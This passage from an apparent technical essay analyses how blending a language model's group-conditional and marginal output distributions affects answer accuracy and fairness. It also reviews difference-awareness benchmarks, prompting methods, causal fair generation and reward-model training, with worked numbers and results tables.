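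## What happens to answer quality and which biases remain

Mixing can lower answer quality by making accurate probabilities less accurate, changing the model's most likely answer, or discarding information that a correct answer needs. A test for one of these problems can miss the other two. COFT lost almost no accuracy on school maths, but a person's sex or race rarely matters to a maths problem.

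The loss of accuracy is easiest to calculate for probabilities. If the hiring model is accurate, so that 80% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants with this record are qualified, a weight of $\lambda$ moves each group's probability $0.2\lambda$ away from the true rate, which gives a squared error of $0.04\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ that is 0.01, a quarter of the error under full correction. If instead the true rate is 60% in both groups and the gap comes entirely from prejudice, the same weight reduces the squared error from 0.04 to 0.01. The model's output is identical in the two cases, so an employer can't tell whether mixing has helped without data on which applicants turned out to be qualified.

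### When the likeliest answer changes

These shifts in probability mostly don't show up in the output when a program always gives the most likely answer. In the hiring example, group B's answer stays no until $\lambda$ passes 0.5, when it changes to yes and the gap between the groups drops from 1 to 0 at once.

A simple formula gives the threshold for any pair of answers. Let $d_p$ be the lead of the model's original top answer over a rival in the conditional distribution, and $d_m$ the rival's lead in the marginal. In the blend, the original answer leads by $(1-\lambda)d_p - \lambda d_m$, which reaches zero at

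$$\lambda^* = \frac{d_p}{d_p + d_m}$$

For group B, the top answer's lead in the conditional distribution and its rival's lead in the marginal are both 0.2, so the answer changes once the marginal's weight exceeds 0.5. If no rival leads in the marginal, the answer never changes. Stronger biases tend to need larger weights. If the probability of yes is 0.95 for A and 0.15 for B, the marginal is 0.55 and the threshold for B rises to 0.875. A fixed weight of 0.6 would therefore correct B's answer in the milder case but not in the more severe one.

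With three possible answers, mixing can also produce a decision that neither group got before. Suppose the probabilities of interview, waiting list and rejection are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for B. The marginal is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so above $\lambda = 0.5$ everyone goes on the waiting list. This may be a reasonable compromise for a hiring decision, but if a factual question has a different right answer for each group, both groups would get a wrong answer.

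### When the attribute matters to the answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. Suppose a prompt describes a young citizen and asks whether the draft applies to them, and the model is right with probability 0.95 for either sex. Its probability of yes is then 0.95 for a man and 0.05 for a woman, and the marginal, with equal shares, is 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the probability of a right answer is

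$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.725$$

The error rate has risen from 5% to 27.5%. At $\lambda = 1$ the program is right half the time, and choosing a different marginal wouldn't help. If the program outputs yes with the same probability $r$ for everyone, it is right with probability $r$ for men and $1-r$ for women, which averages to a half for any $r$.

Measured by mutual information, this correct answer looks far more biased (0.71 bits) than the hiring decision (0.125 bits). Making the answer worse would therefore improve an objective like the one in UDF-MIX more than correcting the hiring model would, unless someone excluded the question beforehand.

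If men and women have equal shares in the marginal, a program that always gives the most likely answer answers the draft question correctly at every weight below 1, because the correct answer remains slightly more likely. But if the program uses the coin-toss version of the rule, it puts the wrong sex in the prompt a quarter of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$ and then confidently gives the wrong answer. If men make up 80% of the marginal, its probability of yes is 0.77, and above $\lambda = 0.625$ every woman gets the wrong most-likely answer while every man still gets the right one. With the same shares and sampled answers at $\lambda = 0.5$, men get a right answer 86% of the time and women 59%.

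### Tests of difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues use *difference awareness* to mean the ability to recognise when groups differ in a way that matters. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as assuming that a fair model treats groups identically. Their own suite has eight benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when US law lets an employer consider religion. The other four concern values, such as which of two assumptions about people would do more harm.

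If a model correctly picks out a group in $a$ of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks one out in $b$ of the 1,000 that don't, its two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{a}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the two new measures, where random guessing scores a third.

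Adding four debiasing instructions from earlier research to the prompts of three larger models lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. Some models also got facts wrong that they had previously got right. One correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it when told to be unbiased. The exception was a benchmark on religious persecution and asylum, perhaps because the instructions made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so no single instruction got the models to treat groups differently only when the difference matters.

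These instructions push towards the same independence as the mixing rule, though they are a different method, and the draft example has the same failure. Mixing also raises a problem on this suite because many questions name both groups among the answers. If a program swapped the two names and averaged the probabilities of the letters (a) and (b), a model that answers correctly would end up at 50–50. Averaging the probabilities of the named groups instead would preserve the correct answer.

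This loss hardly affects scores on general benchmarks such as GSM8K because so few of their questions depend on a person's group. Even if 1% of the questions resembled the one about the draft, a weight of 0.5 would lower accuracy by 22.5 points on those questions but by only about 0.2 points overall, half of COFT's loss on GSM8K. A high general score doesn't imply difference awareness either. Across Wang, Phan and colleagues' ten models, scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose with CtxtAware but did not correlate with DiffAware.

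### Deciding first whether groups differ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognize when groups should be treated differently, but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier judgment. Their procedure has the model first decide whether the situation justifies different treatment, then answer based on that decision. They tested ten models, including Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna from 2026, on the four benchmarks about values. The two-step procedure had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, even though one competing prompt included a pair of examples from the same benchmark.

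DiffAware alone doesn't penalise a model for differentiating between groups when it shouldn't, so this result doesn't show how often that happens. The benchmarks' correct answers are also open to dispute. One benchmark counts it as correct to favour extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, but an answer that rejects this may reflect a different view of fairness rather than an error. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that users may disagree with such answers and recommend choosing benchmarks to suit the task.

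A first step like this could decide whether to mix, setting $\lambda = 0$ where the groups differ and $\lambda = 1$ where they don't. If the step is right 90% of the time, the model answers the draft question correctly with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$, and the average gap in the hiring example falls from 40 points to 4. These results are much better than using one weight for every question. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the tendency to treat groups equally sometimes reappeared in the first step. Mistakes of that kind would make the program mix where the groups differ.

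### Reasoning from facts without the attribute

In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), a different team from UDF-MIX's, separate "objectionable" dependence on a person's group from "neutral" dependence, such as using sex to choose a medical treatment. In their causal model, the group can influence a decision through words that state it or through facts the model has learned to associate with it. They counter these routes with three kinds of instruction, which tell the model to reason from facts that don't mention the group, to assume the groups are equally represented, and not to use the group. They prove that the decision is independent of the group if all three succeed completely.

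Complete independence would be wrong for the draft question, so the instructions alone don't separate objectionable dependence from neutral dependence. Someone still has to choose the questions. The proof also assumes that the model follows the instructions perfectly, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

One experiment used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. For example, a driver offers a teacher a ride, and "she" has an accident on the way. The program first asks the model, without using a pronoun, whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident. It then puts the model's answer before the original question and adds that men and women are equally likely to do either job. The table gives percentage accuracy on the sentences that require world knowledge.

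| Model | Stereotyped pronoun, before | Stereotyped pronoun, after | Other pronoun, before | Other pronoun, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 43.0 | 73.3 | 61.1 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 74.1 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.6 | 90.2 | 95.7 |

The accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank for every model, but for different reasons. GPT-4 became much better at the counter-stereotyped sentences and lost little accuracy on the stereotyped ones. Claude 2's gap shrank mainly because it got worse at the stereotyped sentences. On easier sentences that can be resolved by grammar alone, Claude 2 lost about 12 points of average accuracy while its gap shrank by less than one point.

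Some of the lost accuracy may have come from stereotypes. Without correction, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to 15.9% of the stereotyped sentences despite getting the pronoun-free question wrong. The new prompt reduced that share to 6.0%.

The "before" columns can also be used to predict how the mixing rule would perform. At $\lambda = 1$, a program would put "he" or "she" into each sentence at random, so its accuracy on both versions would be the average of the two original scores. This would close the gap without changing average accuracy. That average is about 5 points higher than the prompting method's for Claude 2, equal to it for GPT-3.5, and about 5 points lower for GPT-4. Prompting can do better than mixing when it improves reasoning, because better reasoning can add right answers instead of only redistributing them between groups.

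This is a calculation, not a test. Li, Tang and colleagues and both studies of difference awareness changed the prompts rather than blending output distributions. Matton and colleagues ran the closest experiments, averaging over every value of the attribute, but only at full strength and on two classification tasks.

Ignoring an irrelevant attribute can also improve accuracy. Li, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. They had it first answer a version about "Person X" and "Person Y", then told it not to use the social category. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.6% on questions about socio-economic status and from 74.2% to 97.7% on questions about religion. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models may have less to gain.

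### Choosing which causal paths to keep

A causal method can remove one influence of sex while keeping another. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes an analyst who wants invented stories about job applicants in which sex has no direct effect on salary, but who accepts salary differences that arise because men and women have different levels of education. US discrimination law has a related idea, *business necessity*, which can justify using a factor even if it produces a gap between groups.

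The program, CFG, identifies the attributes given and requested in a prompt. It estimates how these attributes are distributed in survey data and obtains a diagram of which attributes affect which. The user then selects the effects to remove, and the program adjusts the data in causal order. Finally, it draws a set of values, such as a degree and a salary, and the language model writes a story around them. CFG therefore replaces the model's own probabilities for education or salary with those of an adjusted population, instead of mixing them with another distribution.

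Okanović and colleagues tested four models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. They separated the direct effect of sex or race from the indirect effect through earlier attributes and from the background association due to factors such as age. Intermediate attributes, such as income or obesity, can affect final ones, such as drug use or diabetes. The table shows the average size of the two effects and the background association, in percentage points, in the original population and in the stories after removal.

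| Effect removed | Intermediate, population | Intermediate, stories | Final, population | Final, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Background | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (overall gap) | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

When the synthetic population kept the paths through education, the salary gap fell only from 9.27 to 4.15 points. The remaining gap is consistent with allowing those paths, although the measurements can't fully separate permitted effects from leftover bias. CFG needs suitable population data and a credible causal diagram, and with a wrong diagram it would remove the wrong effects. It suits invented profiles better than decisions about real applicants, because a program can't resample a real person's education.

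Mixing can similarly keep a path if it starts at the right point in the text. Suppose half of the men and 30% of the women in a model's stories have degrees. The model gives graduates a high salary with probability 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women. For people without degrees, the probabilities are 0.3 for men and 0.1 for women. Overall, 50% of the men and 22% of the women have high salaries. The program could leave education unchanged and apply $\lambda = 1$, with equal shares, only when the model writes the salary. The probability of a high salary then becomes 0.6 for all graduates and 0.2 for everyone else, so 40% of the men and 32% of the women have high salaries. The remaining 8-point gap comes entirely from education.

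### Comparing open-ended answers

Most of these tests reduce an answer to a choice or a category, which misses differences in advice and tone. Demir and colleagues had three language models grade free-form answers on whether the advice, assumed competence and tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unsolicited comments on the person's group. Each model saw only one answer and had to grade it against a hypothetical prompt with the group changed. Agreement between the models was only fair after correcting for chance, so single grades are noisy and averages over many answers are more trustworthy.

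A small model fine-tuned on prompts that mentioned no demographic group gave even-handed but not very helpful answers. Reinforcement learning with a *reward model*, which scores answers, then made its answers more helpful but also more biased. The bias increased partly because the reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and the small model learned to write such answers.

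The most successful of four remedies takes the answers written for men, swaps the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for women. It does the same with women's answers under the man's prompt, and penalises any difference in average score. It received the highest grades from the judges and reduced helpfulness only slightly. But all four remedies only slowed the growth of bias, and none made the model as even-handed as it was originally.

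A remedy that did worse is the most instructive for the mixing rule because it trains the model to give similar next-token probabilities under both prompts, much as mixing at every token does. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice tests, but its longer answers to the two prompts diverged. It described a "male" change-management executive's role as general leadership, but a "female" one's as championing gender inclusion. Although the average divergence per token was only 0.007, the small differences built up into different advice, and the lower of the two answers' grades was about 27 out of 100.

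Ordinary reinforcement learning looked unbiased on the BBQ bias benchmark, even though the judges' grades fell on all four criteria. A mixing method could likewise do well on BBQ and still give men and women different advice in long answers.

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues added prompts where the group does matter, such as a request for notable female filmmakers, and applied the remedies only to prompts where it doesn't. The judges' grades for answers that should depend on the group stayed close to their starting level, whereas ordinary training lowered them. But with the best remedy, the model answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer distinguished between groups, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as without any remedy. Training on both kinds of prompt helped the model tell them apart, though not reliably.

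### Biases that remain in the marginal

Mixing can't correct a bias that is the same whatever sex the prompt states. Suppose a model undervalues nursing experience and gives a nurse of either sex an interview with probability 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an equally qualified technician. Each applicant's conditional and marginal distributions are the same, so no value of $\lambda$ changes these probabilities. Women would still lose more interviews than men if most of the nurses were women.

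The marginal also retains any prejudice in the distributions it averages. If every applicant in the original hiring example deserved a probability of 0.8, full mixing would raise B from 0.4 to 0.6 and lower A from 0.8 to 0.6, so the average shortfall would stay at 0.2. The same applies to the answers about executives. With equal shares of men and women, half of each group would get the answer about gender inclusion and half the one about leadership. The stereotyped answer would be as common as before, but men would get it as often as women.

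Mixing also does not remove the stereotypes a model adds when the prompt states no sex. CFG covers some of these cases. When the task is to give a person's sex from their age, education and employment, the program draws it from the adjusted population. In the synthetic population, this reduced the employment gap between the sexes from 8.44 to 0.97 points. A simpler remedy is to show both possibilities. Wang, Phan and colleagues point to translation software that renders a genderless Turkish sentence as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

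Error rates can also differ between groups, even when the stated group has no effect on the model's decisions. Suppose a model accepts applicants who have a certain certificate and rejects everyone else, and that 80% of the qualified A applicants have the certificate but only 50% of the qualified B applicants do. The true-positive rates are then 80% and 50% at every $\lambda$. Equalizing them without changing A's results or using other information would require accepting some B applicants without the certificate while rejecting A applicants with the same record, which is the kind of dependence on the group that mixing removes.
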